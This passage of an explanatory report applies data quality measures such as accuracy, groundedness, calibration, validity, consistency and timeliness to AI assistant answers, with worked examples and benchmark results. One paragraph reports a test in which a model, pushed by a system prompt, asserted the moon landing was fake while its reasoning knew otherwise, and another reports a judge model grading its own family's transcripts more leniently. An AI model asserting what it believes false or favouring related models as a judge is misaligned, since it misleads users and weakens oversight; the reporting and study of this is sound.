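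Often there is no reference, as with the 303 heart patient records. Darapaneni and colleagues entered the records' accuracy and consistency as "not assessable", and argue that this is the honest score and the one the people governing the data should see. An average of the percentages they could compute would look excellent, even though they had not checked any value against a patient's chart.

A reference may cover only part of a fact. Darapaneni and colleagues give an address that fails postal validation as an example of an accuracy defect. But a postal file only lists addresses that exist. If a customer lives at number 21 and her record says 12, the record passes as long as the street has a number 12. Catching the mistake requires a reference that connects the customer to her house, such as a record of a recent delivery.

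Measured accuracy also depends on which records are compared. Suppose a retailer checks its telephone numbers by calling 2,000 customers and asking whoever answers to confirm the details. Customers with wrong numbers never pick up, so the check will show nearly perfect accuracy. Darapaneni and colleagues warn against such convenience samples and against weak rules that count a field as good just because it isn't empty.

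### How the reference changes with the kind of information

Darapaneni and colleagues restate the six dimensions for three kinds of information an AI system handles. Retrieved information is the passages a search step finds. Inferred information is a value a model works out, such as the probability a customer will cancel a subscription. Generated information is the text of an answer. They describe the restatement as their own synthesis, so it is a proposal rather than an established standard.

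| Dimension | Retrieved passages | Inferred values | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Relevance to the query | Calibration, and error rate on a labelled test set | Faithfulness to the retrieved passages, and factual error rate where a reference exists |
| Completeness | The documents contain what users need | The training data cover the range of cases | The answer covers the question and uses the available context |
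| Consistency | The same query gives the same results | The same input gives the same output across runs and versions | Rephrased and repeated questions get equivalent answers, which agree with the passages |
| Timeliness | The index quickly reflects changes in the sources | The model still fits the world it predicts | The context is current, and the user knows the knowledge cutoff |
| Validity | Passages are well formed and within the query's authorised scope | Outputs have a permitted type and range | The answer follows the required format and policy |
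| Uniqueness | No duplicate passages | One prediction per entity per decision | No repeated or self-contradictory statements |
| Added dimension | Authorisation: the user may see every passage | Explainability: someone can trace the inference to its inputs | Groundedness: claims trace to a source |

Accuracy changes the most. For retrieved passages, it measures relevance instead of truth. The usual measures are precision, the share of returned passages that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant passages that the system returned. If a firm's files contain four passages about parental leave and the system returns three of them along with two irrelevant passages, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4, even if all three give the wrong number of weeks.

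The accuracy of inferred values is partly a matter of calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the predictions are right. Of the customers given a 0.8 probability of cancelling, for example, about eight in ten should cancel. A single customer either cancels or doesn't, so calibration can be measured only across a group of predictions.

For Darapaneni and colleagues, the reference therefore depends on the kind of data: collected data is checked against the world, retrieved passages against the corpus (the whole collection of documents), inferred values against a labelled test set, and generated text against the retrieved context. In their view, a single accuracy figure for a RAG system is worthless unless the organisation states which of these references it used.

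The last of these moves makes the retrieved context the reference, so an assistant that repeats "12 weeks" from an outdated handbook counts as accurate. The proposal partly allows for this by adding a factual error rate "where one exists", but it then uses one name for two different measures, and the first, agreement with the retrieved context, largely overlaps with groundedness. It is clearer to use "accuracy" for the share of claims that are true of the world and "groundedness" for the comparison with documents. A firm can then measure both and see where they differ.

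### Accuracy, groundedness and calibration in one answer

Suppose the assistant answers an employee's question about parental leave with ten claims, and the firm's documents support nine of them. Two of those nine are false because the handbook is out of date. It lists 12 weeks of leave, although the policy is now 16, and it requires a paper application form that the firm has abolished. The tenth claim, that the payroll office closes at four on Fridays, is true but appears in no document.

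| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document supports the claim | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| No document supports the claim | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Groundedness is 9/10 and accuracy is 8/10. Those two figures alone are not enough to work out how many claims were both supported and true. In general, if g is groundedness and a is accuracy, the share of claims that are both supported and true is between g + a − 1 and the smaller of g and a. Here that means seven or eight claims out of ten.

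Repairs also affect the two measures differently. If the steward updates the handbook and the assistant repeats the new text, accuracy rises to 10/10 while groundedness stays at 9/10. If the firm instead tells the assistant to leave out anything the documents do not support, groundedness rises to 9/9, but accuracy falls to 7/9, or 78 percent, because the assistant drops a true claim and keeps both false ones.

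Calibration requires something more from the assistant, a stated confidence in each claim. If it gives 80 percent for each of the ten, it is perfectly calibrated on this answer, since eight are true. If it gives 95 percent for each, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. With more claims, a common method is to sort them into bins of similar confidence and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

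ECE stands for expected calibration error, N is the number of claims, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those that are true, and conf_b is their average stated confidence.

An assistant that gives 80 percent for all ten claims has a perfect ECE of zero, but it doesn't help the employee tell which claims to ignore. An assistant that gives 100 percent for the eight true claims and 0 percent for the two false ones does help her, and its ECE is also zero. The Brier score distinguishes the two. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. The first assistant scores 0.16 and the second scores 0, the best possible score.

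### Splitting an answer into claims

Counting claims is easy when the example supplies them. A real answer is continuous prose, and checking it usually takes four steps:

1. A person or a language model splits the text into short statements that each assert one thing.
2. The checker rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the firm's parental leave".
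3. The checker sets aside statements that are not factual, such as greetings and advice.
4. For each remaining claim, the checker looks for evidence and marks the claim as right, wrong or impossible to decide.

In the fourth step, the evidence for checking groundedness is the documents the system retrieved, so the firm needs a log of them. The evidence for checking accuracy is the best available information about the world, and getting it may mean asking the directors what they agreed.

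Each step allows choices that alter the score. Suppose only the number of weeks is wrong in the sentence "Since 2024, full-time staff have had 12 weeks of paid leave, which they book through the HR portal." One checker might split the sentence into five claims, covering the year, the staff, the number of weeks, the pay and the portal, and record an error rate of 20 percent. Another might treat it as one claim and record 100 percent. Fine splitting favors wordy assistants, because each obvious remark they add counts as another correct claim and lowers the error rate.

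Splitting an answer into separate claims can also destroy its meaning. "You get 16 weeks after a year's service" is true, but splitting it into "you get 16 weeks" and "the rule mentions a year's service" removes the link between them. The first claim is then false for someone with less than a year's service. An answer can also omit the condition even though every claim it makes is true. An accuracy score cannot reflect that omission because it counts only the claims in the answer.

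Organisations must also decide whether to count wrong claims or answers that contain at least one wrong claim. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports both measures for four models from 2024 and 2025, using the kinds of questions people ask ChatGPT.

| Model | Share of claims that are wrong | Share of responses with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per response |
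|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The share of claims that were wrong was 2.8 times as high for o3 as for gpt-5-thinking, and the share of responses containing errors was 4.6 times as high. The bottom two models also switch places between the two measures, though the differences between them are small enough to be noise.

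The error rate per claim is hard to convert into the error rate per response. A typical gpt-5-thinking response contained about 7.5 claims. If each had an independent 4.5 percent chance of being wrong, about 29 percent of responses (1 − 0.955^7.5) would contain at least one error. The chart shows 4.8 percent, partly because it counts only major errors. Errors may also be concentrated in a few responses. A company that reads "4.5 percent of claims" as "4.5 percent of customers misled" could be overestimating or underestimating that number.

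### Factual questions without documents

Some tests give the model no documents and no web search, so that it has to answer from its weights. Groundedness then has nothing to refer to, and the reference is an answer key. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from a company that compares AI models, is a test of this kind with questions on business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. It separates right answers from wrong ones and from abstentions, and combines them in three figures:

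- Accuracy is right answers ÷ all questions.
- The hallucination rate is wrong answers ÷ all questions that the model did not answer correctly, which include abstentions and partial answers.
- The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator is only the questions a model did not answer correctly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article about an earlier version of the test, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and under that definition the two would add up to 142 percent of answers. The model got 88 percent of the remaining 46 percent wrong, which is about 40 percent of all questions. Subtracting 40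 from 54 gives 14, close to the published net score of 13.

The same arithmetic gives the separate shares for newer models. Artificial Analysis reports an accuracy of 68 percent and a net score of 46 for Claude Fable 5.1, so 22 percent of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score s of 0.54 and a hallucination rate h of 0.11, so its accuracy is (s + h)/(1 + h), or about 59 percent.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly answered | Net score |
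|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

(The first row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but it also gave nearly five times as many wrong answers. Another Gemini 4 model, Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. It was not among the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

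A model with very little knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B first on the earlier version of the test, with a rate of 1 percent. A model this small can reach that rate only by declining nearly every question it cannot answer.

Newer models have since taken the lead in accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from mid-November, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. A model can rank high for accuracy and still give many wrong answers, as Fable 5.1 does, so a buyer would need the other two shares as well. Models have improved quickly on all of these measures. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. The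 current version is also harder, because the company removed questions that most models had started answering correctly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the company's own results on the public questions of AA-Omniscience for Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Measured by accuracy alone, the model improved, but its net score of 0.57 (57 on the other scale) was slightly below that of Mythos 5, a difference within the margin of error.

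At about the same time, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a net score of 43. The two scores for the same weights differ by 14 points, more than the 8 points between first and third place in the current ranking. Using public questions is unlikely to explain the gap, since Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between public and private questions across 86 models. Fable 5.1 passes some sensitive questions to a less capable model, which may account for part of the gap, and differences in prompts or grading may account for more. Scores from different testers are therefore not interchangeable, even when the test has the same name.

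A model's accuracy without documents does not reliably predict its accuracy with them. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1 percent of a set of difficult questions correctly in April 2026, was unsure about 12.9 percent, and got the other 27 percent wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised set of short questions, it answered 70.2 percent correctly from memory, while models with web search score close to the maximum on the original SimpleQA.

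A model may also have the right answer and not give it. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on MASK, a test whose reference is the model's own stated belief. The test first elicits that belief, then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure. Mythos 5.1 contradicted its stated beliefs more often than other recent Claude models did. When the system prompt pushed it to, it wrote that the moon landing was fake, although its reasoning recognised the claim as false. An operator's instructions can therefore lower accuracy in ways that a list of factual questions would not reveal.

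### The judge model's own errors

Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so organisations commonly use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Like a medical test, a judge model produces false positives and false negatives, and its results can be corrected in the same way.

Let e be the true share of false answers. The judge flags a share s of the false answers and passes a share c of the true ones, so it wrongly flags 1 − c of the true ones. The share of all answers that it flags is

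f = s·e + (1 − c)(1 − e)

Solving for e gives

e = (f − (1 − c)) / (s − (1 − c))

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, used in epidemiology, can correct a measured error rate for the judge's own mistakes. Suppose the judge flags 10 percent of all answers, and is known to flag 85 percent of false answers and 5 percent of true ones. The estimated error rate is then (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05) = 6.25 percent.

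Out of 1,000 answers, about 63 would then be false. The judge would flag 53 of these and miss the other 9 or 10. It would also flag 47 true answers, so if a steward sent all 100 flagged answers for correction, nearly half would have nothing wrong with them.

Uncorrected rates also understate improvement. If the firm halved its true error rate to about 3.1 percent, the share of answers the judge flags would fall only from 10 to 7.5 percent, because most of the false alarms would remain. A manager comparing the two raw figures would conclude that errors had dropped by a quarter.

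The correction depends heavily on how well the firm knows s and c. To estimate them, people have to check a sample of answers and compare their verdicts with the judge's. Suppose they examine 200 true answers and the judge passes 190, or 95 percent. The judge's real pass rate for true answers could plausibly be between about 92 and 98 percent. The estimated error rate would be 2.6 percent at the low end of that range and 9.6 percent at the high end. If the judge flagged only 4 percent of answers while the firm assumed 5 percent false alarms, the formula would give a negative error rate, a sign that at least one of the inputs is wrong.

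Values of s and c that a firm measured on one kind of question may not hold for another. In *Tampering with Large Language Models*, Overton, Robison and Sheneman (2025) reviewed research on models that classify and annotate text. They found that models often matched or outperformed human coders, but struggled to match subject experts in highly specialised fields. The studies they reviewed used models that are now old, but a firm that calibrated its judge on questions about opening hours still should not assume the same rates for questions about pension law.

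The judge and the model may also share mistakes. If both learned the same misconception from similar training text, the judge will pass answers that repeat it. Giving the judge an answer key or a source document to compare answers against makes it rely less on its own knowledge. The accuracy of its verdicts is then limited by the accuracy of that reference, and even SimpleQA's answer key probably contains some mistakes.

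A model used as a judge may also favour output from related models. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of bad conduct, such as misleading output, and told it either that Claude had written them or that another company's model had. It graded the same transcripts more leniently when told that Claude was the author, but the difference was small, about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. The experiment tested conduct rather than factual claims and changed only the author's name, so it does not rule out a preference for answers worded the way the judge would word them.

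### How many answers to check

Even if every check is correct, checking a sample gives only an estimate of the error rate. Suppose experts check 300 randomly drawn answers and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5 percent when p is just under 1 percent, so the true error rate could still be about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, when n answers contain no errors, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Showing that errors are rarer than one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 answers without an error.

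The rule assumes that the checkers catch every false answer. If they catch only 85 percent, the limit for 300 answers rises to about 1.2 percent. The judge model from the earlier example would flag about 15 of 300 answers even if all of them were true, so a sample with no flagged answers would be suspicious.

Comparing two systems takes far more data than checking one. If 5 percent of a sample of 300 answers are wrong, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between an assistant that errs in 5 percent of answers and one that errs in 4 percent, a firm would need to check roughly 6,700 answers from each.

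Claims in the same answer often come from the same passage or the same misunderstanding, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Counting each claim as independent therefore overstates the sample size. If there are m claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between them, N claims carry about as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, 300 answers with ten claims each yield 3,000 claims, but at a correlation of 0.2 these are equivalent to only about 1,070 independent claims.

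A random sample also reflects how often people ask about each subject. If one question in 200 is about parental leave, a sample of 300 will contain 1.5 such questions on average and has a 22 percent chance of containing none. A firm that cares especially about leave has to draw a separate sample of those questions.

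## Completeness, consistency and validity of generated answers

Comparing answers with a reference takes experts, time and large samples. Validity, completeness and consistency are popular dimensions for records partly because software can score them without a reference, by applying format rules, counting empty fields and comparing copies. All three have counterparts for generated answers, but the scores are harder to obtain or easier to misread.

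### Answers that are valid and false

Validity is the easiest of the three to apply to generated answers. A firm can require its assistant to reply in a fixed format, such as a whole number of weeks between 0 and 52, a yes or no for pay, and a section number from the handbook. Software can enforce this format while the model writes. Before each token, it sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, and the model chooses among the rest. This technique, called constrained decoding, guarantees that a finished answer fits the format, but the answer can still be wrong. For example, "12, yes, section 4" is valid even if the policy is 16 weeks.

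Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested constrained decoding on five models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights and 14 tasks, such as extracting the details of a receipt. Without constraints, 79 to 100 percent of outputs fitted the required format, depending on the model. With constraints, all of them did. Some content also improved, because two models had been writing prices as text instead of numbers. But the smallest model still got at most 94 percent of the content right. A rigid format can even do harm, since it may leave a small model no room for intermediate steps. The result to worry about is an incorrect answer that fits the required format, which *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls "wrong answer, valid schema".

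Larger models can also return complete, correctly formatted answers that contain wrong values. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema to fill in. On 5,000 records, GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97 percent of the time and supplied 99.6 percent of the required fields, but only 82.5 percent of its values matched the reference. Fewer than half of its records were entirely correct. In a record based on a meeting transcript, a model gave the target customers' age as "25 to 35" instead of "15 to 35 years", an error that no format rule would catch.

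The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat. It counts "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American", and it penalises correct list items given in the wrong order. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scored 89 percent. Singh and colleagues, who work for a software vendor, also switched off the models' reasoning wherever they could, so current systems may well do better in ordinary use.

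Data managers confused validity with accuracy long before language models. In a May 2026 dissertation, a doctoral student at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock compared nine widely used data quality frameworks with Wang and Strong's dimensions. The frameworks put more weight on dimensions that rules can check, such as validity, completeness and uniqueness, than on those that concern meaning, such as accuracy, relevancy and believability. The student calls it a persistent misconception that data are accurate if they pass validation.

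The student then ran a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers successive rounds of questions. Fifteen experts responded to 23 statements and seven open questions. In a second round, fourteen experts ranked the dimensions concerned with meaning. The experts strongly agreed that data quality practice must change for generative AI and gave high priority to accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness.

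The panel had only fifteen members, so one changed answer would move a result by almost 7 percentage points. Experts in data quality may also be inclined to think it deserves more attention. The comparison of frameworks is firmer evidence, but it covers what the frameworks recommend, which may differ from what organisations do. Neither part measured whether changing priorities would reduce wrong answers.

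John Talburt, who supervised the dissertation, had explained the confusion between verification and validation in *Data Validation*, a 2024 column in the data management newsletter TDAN. Verifying a value means comparing it with the correct one, while validating it only means looking for signs that it is wrong. Talburt recommends a method by the consultant Tom Redman, in which experts review about 100 records, including ones that passed every rule. The same method works for generated answers, and the mistakes it uncovers can suggest new rules. A new rule that looks up the number of weeks in the personnel department's table will catch the incorrect answer of 12 weeks, but it is an accuracy check because it depends on an authoritative source.

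### Omissions and abstentions

An empty database field contains a null, a marker for a missing value that software can count. Suppose employees must apply for parental leave eight weeks ahead, but the assistant mentions only the 16 weeks of leave at full pay. The answer seems complete, and nothing in it marks the missing deadline.

*From Performance to Purpose* defines an answer's completeness as how fully the answer covers the aspects of a question that the intended use requires, so somebody has to list those aspects first. For parental leave, a steward might list the number of weeks, the pay, the required year of service, the deadline and the person to contact. The answer above would then score 2/5. A firm can write such lists for its most common questions, but not for every question an employee might ask.

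A list of required elements can also be too lenient. Chavan asked the models for two actions, a web search and an e-mail, but the schema required only one. The smallest model produced just the search, so its output counted as valid although half the task was missing. Llama 3.2 1B produced both and received full marks, although the body of its e-mail read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

An abstention differs from an omission because the user can see that information is missing. "I could not find the deadline" works like a null value, which the firm can log and count. The abstention is still a mistake if the handbook contains the deadline.

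### Coverage and selective risk

Two measures describe how an assistant that sometimes abstains performs. If it receives N questions, answers C of them correctly and W wrongly, and declines the rest, then

coverage = (C + W) / N

selective risk = W / (C + W)

Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, has to be read together with selective risk, the error rate among those answers. In the AA-Omniscience results, counting partial answers as unanswered, Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 90 percent of the questions and got 24 percent of those answers wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered 63 percent and got 7 percent of those wrong.

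Suppose a firm tests its assistant on 1,000 questions and sorts the answers by the assistant's stated confidence. Of the 600 high-confidence answers, 582 are right, compared with 200 of the 250 medium-confidence answers and 60 of the 150 low-confidence answers. The firm can choose how much confidence to require before the assistant answers.

| The assistant answers | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Selective risk |
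|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 842 | 158 | 0 | 100% | 15.8% |
| With medium or high confidence | 782 | 68 | 150 | 85% | 8.0% |
| With high confidence only | 582 | 18 | 400 | 60% | 3.0% |

Declining the low-confidence questions prevents 90 wrong answers but loses 60 right ones. Declining the medium group as well prevents 50 more wrong answers but loses 200 more right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. This approach works only if stated confidence is related to correctness. Otherwise, every group would be about 84 percent right, and declining questions would lower coverage without lowering the error rate among the remaining answers.

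### Prompting and training models to abstain

Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested a way to make models abstain by prompting alone. The model lists the information it needs to answer a question, then rates its confidence in each piece from 0 to 1. It answers only if the average reaches 0.9. Şenol gave eleven models the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

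When the models had to answer every question, 13.1 percent of their answers were wrong. With the new prompt, they answered 87.6 percent of the questions (coverage) and got 10.3 percent of those answers wrong (selective risk). On average, each model declined about 100 questions and would have got 31 percent of them wrong. That is better than the 13 percent expected from declining at random, but the models still withheld about two right answers for every wrong one. Eight of the eleven models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, scored about 89 percent when they had to answer every question. These models differ so much in ability that their similar scores suggest the test has a ceiling, which would leave little room for abstention to improve the results.

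Şenol found a larger effect in five models on 300 open questions from another set, Natural Questions. Selective risk, the share of given answers that were wrong, fell from 41 to 33 percent, with a coverage of 83 percent.

Developers can also change the rewards in training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r points for "I don't know". Like the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, these rewards set a confidence threshold: answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. With r = −0.5, that threshold is 0.25, the chance that a blind guess among four options is right, and neither model abstained on a four-option medical exam.

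With r = 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.65. Qwen3-4B then abstained on 41 percent of the questions, and its selective risk was 18 percent, compared with 29 percent when it only had the option to abstain. Its share of correct answers also fell, from 65 to 48 percent. The other model, Granite 3.3 2B, abstained on every question. It had been right only 47 percent of the time, and at that accuracy a model that cannot distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones earns the most reward by never answering. The test contained only about 100 questions, so these figures are rough.

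The method failed on open-ended mathematics. This kind of training can reinforce only what a model already produces, and Granite almost never wrote "I don't know". Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30 percent of the answers with "I don't know". Afterwards it abstained on 39 percent of the problems and got 26 percent wrong, compared with 34 percent wrong after the rewards alone. But its selective risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, was higher, at 43 percent, because it had not learned which problems to abstain on.

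### Why the same question gets different answers

Consistency in a database means that copies of the same fact agree. A mismatch such as "Weber" and "Webber" shows that at least one copy is wrong, but not which. Two copies that both read "Webber" can still be wrong, because the error may have been copied from one to the other. A model keeps no second copy of an answer, so a firm that wants to check consistency has to ask the question again and compare the answers.

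*From Performance to Purpose* distinguishes reproducibility, meaning consistent answers to identical prompts, from robustness, meaning consistent answers to reworded prompts. Firms that move to a new version of a model also want correct answers to stay the same.

Answers to identical prompts vary mainly because the software samples tokens at random, and setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation. Some can remain because servers process many requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. In a RAG system, rewording a question can also change which passages the search step returns. For example, "How long is parental leave?" and "When do I have to be back after the baby?" have different embeddings, so they may retrieve different passages.

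How much a model's answers vary depends on the task. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate course, who put each question to a model 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, an average of 89 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a question matched its most common answer. On competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, the average was only 46 percent. Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from the position of the options. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that when Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50 to 29 percent.

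### Detecting errors from disagreement

If a model gives four different years for the same event, at least three are wrong. Several methods use such disagreement to flag likely errors without a reference answer. Semantic entropy, one of the best known, measures how much repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning.

The software first collects several answers to the same question. A second model then compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "in 1987" and "the firm opened it in 1987" count as one. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy, in the form that *HalluScan* (2026) gives, is

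H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Suppose a model answers the question about the small firm's second workshop ten times. It gives 1987 four times, 1988 three times and three other years once each, so the entropy H is about 1.42. H would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. The firm would choose a limit for H and send answers above it to a person.

Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The table gives the AUROC range for five of them across four models with 3 to 14 billion weights.

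| Detector | Basis of the score | General questions | RAG answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating of its answer | 0.62–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings over five answers | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | Whether other answers support or contradict the first | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 |
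| SAPLMA | A classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.74–0.81 | 0.70–0.78 |

Semantic entropy did poorly here, and perplexity did better using only a single answer and much less computation. SAPLMA did best, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model do not have. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, so some of the detectors' apparent mistakes may be errors in its labels.

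Other tests of semantic entropy give differing results. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports scores of 0.67 to 0.83 on an older small model, depending on the dataset. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.60 for semantic entropy alone and 0.82 for a detector that combines it with 30 other signals. A firm therefore has to test a detector on its own questions rather than rely on a published score. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) notes the general weakness that a handful of samples may miss an answer the model could also plausibly have given.

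### Models that are consistently wrong

Comparing a model's repeated answers doesn't reveal an error that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the first. They tested semantic entropy, which measures how much answers vary in meaning, across four models and two question sets. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on other errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones, mostly worse than chance. Correct answers sometimes vary a little and self-consistent errors don't, so semantic entropy ranks these errors among the answers least likely to be wrong.

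Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors. Newer results fit this pattern. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models made very few errors on an official American law school admission test and repeated them in all five attempts.

Althoubi tested whether written-out reasoning makes models more likely to repeat the same wrong answer, using Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights. The test measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model's wrong answers to a sum are 7, 7, 7 and 9, for example, three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.5. On a set of mathematics problems, reasoning raised the average from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one, and it rose in all ten comparisons.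 Reasoning also made the models right much more often, and the share of problems on which they failed more than half the time fell from 37 to 14 percent. A firm that switches to a reasoning model can therefore expect fewer errors, but asking the same question repeatedly will expose a smaller proportion of them.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) calls agreement among a model's answers "graded evidence, not certification". In every comparison in Ding's data, models more often answered a question correctly when their answers to it agreed more, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. GPQA questions are much harder than most that employees ask, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so the figure is a reason for caution rather than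 an estimate of how often a company assistant would be wrong.

A second model can catch some errors that asking the same model repeatedly misses. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues had a second model read each answer and trained a classifier on that model's internal states. Combining this classifier with one for the original model improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test. However, errors are not fully independent across models. Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong option more often than expected by chance.

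These comparisons don't help much with record errors. If the search step supplies the outdated handbook every time, the model will give the same outdated answer of 12 weeks all ten times, and so will a second model that reads the same page. The retailer has the same problem when both of its databases contain "Webber".

### Uniqueness

Uniqueness is the data quality dimension that applies least well to generated answers. In a database, a second record for the same customer is a fault, because the firm may send two bills or count one person twice. A generated answer does not represent something that should occur only once. If 500 employees ask about parental leave, the firm wants 500 answers with the same content. Darapaneni and colleagues redefine uniqueness as the absence of repeated or self-contradictory statements within an answer, but repetition is mostly a matter of style and self-contradiction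 is a failure of consistency. In its original sense, uniqueness applies only to the source documents. If these include five copies of one page, the search step may retrieve only those copies.

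## Timeliness of model knowledge and source documents

The old handbook was accurate when the firm wrote it and became wrong only when the policy changed. Data managers can estimate timeliness without checking each value against the world if they know the value's age and how fast such values change. Both are hard to determine for a language model's knowledge.

### Two formulas for records

Heinrich, Kaiser and Klier (2007), in *How to Measure Data Quality?*, restate a formula that Ballou and colleagues published in 1998:

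timeliness = max(0, 1 − age / shelf life)^s

Shelf life is how long a value lasts, and experts choose the exponent s to make the timeliness score fall faster or slower as the value ages. With s = 1, a two-year-old telephone number with a shelf life of eight years scores 0.75. This score equals the probability that the number still works only if all numbers expire within eight years and are equally likely to do so at any time in that period. Assuming a maximum age suits bank cards with a fixed expiry date but not surnames, which have no maximum age.

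Heinrich and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that is a probability from the start:

timeliness = exp(−decline × age)

The decline rate is roughly the share of values that go out of date in a year. Heinrich and colleagues used German statistics on marriages and house moves to estimate rates of 0.02 for surnames and 0.10 for addresses, and a mobile phone company's historical data to estimate a rate of 0.4 for a customer's tariff. At these rates, a two-year-old address and a six-month-old tariff have the same probability of being current, 0.82. For one customer, they averaged the probabilities for names, address and tariff, weighted by importance, and got 88 percent. If changes are independent, however, the probability that every item is current is about 67 percent.

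The exponential formula assumes that an old value is no more likely to expire next year than a new one. *DQ Metrics*, a later paper by Heinrich, Kaiser and Klier, gives student status as a counterexample, since someone in their twelfth semester is closer to graduating than someone in their eighth. After fitting a different curve to university data, they used it to choose customers for a student offer. Of the customers chosen by sales and the probability of still being a student, 11.5 percent accepted, compared with 5.7 percent of those chosen by sales alone. (They altered the company's figures for confidentiality.)

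### Applying the formula to a knowledge cutoff

Suppose a model has learned a directory of office-holders that was correct at its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. If 10 percent of the office-holders change each year, then 18 months after the cutoff the model is out of date on 1 − 0.9^1.5, or about 15 percent, of them. This estimate assumes that the changes are spread evenly over time. If most of the officials face election on the same day, the model may be almost fully current the day before and badly out of date soon after.

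The same 18 months affect other facts very differently. The table uses the decline rates from the customer example.

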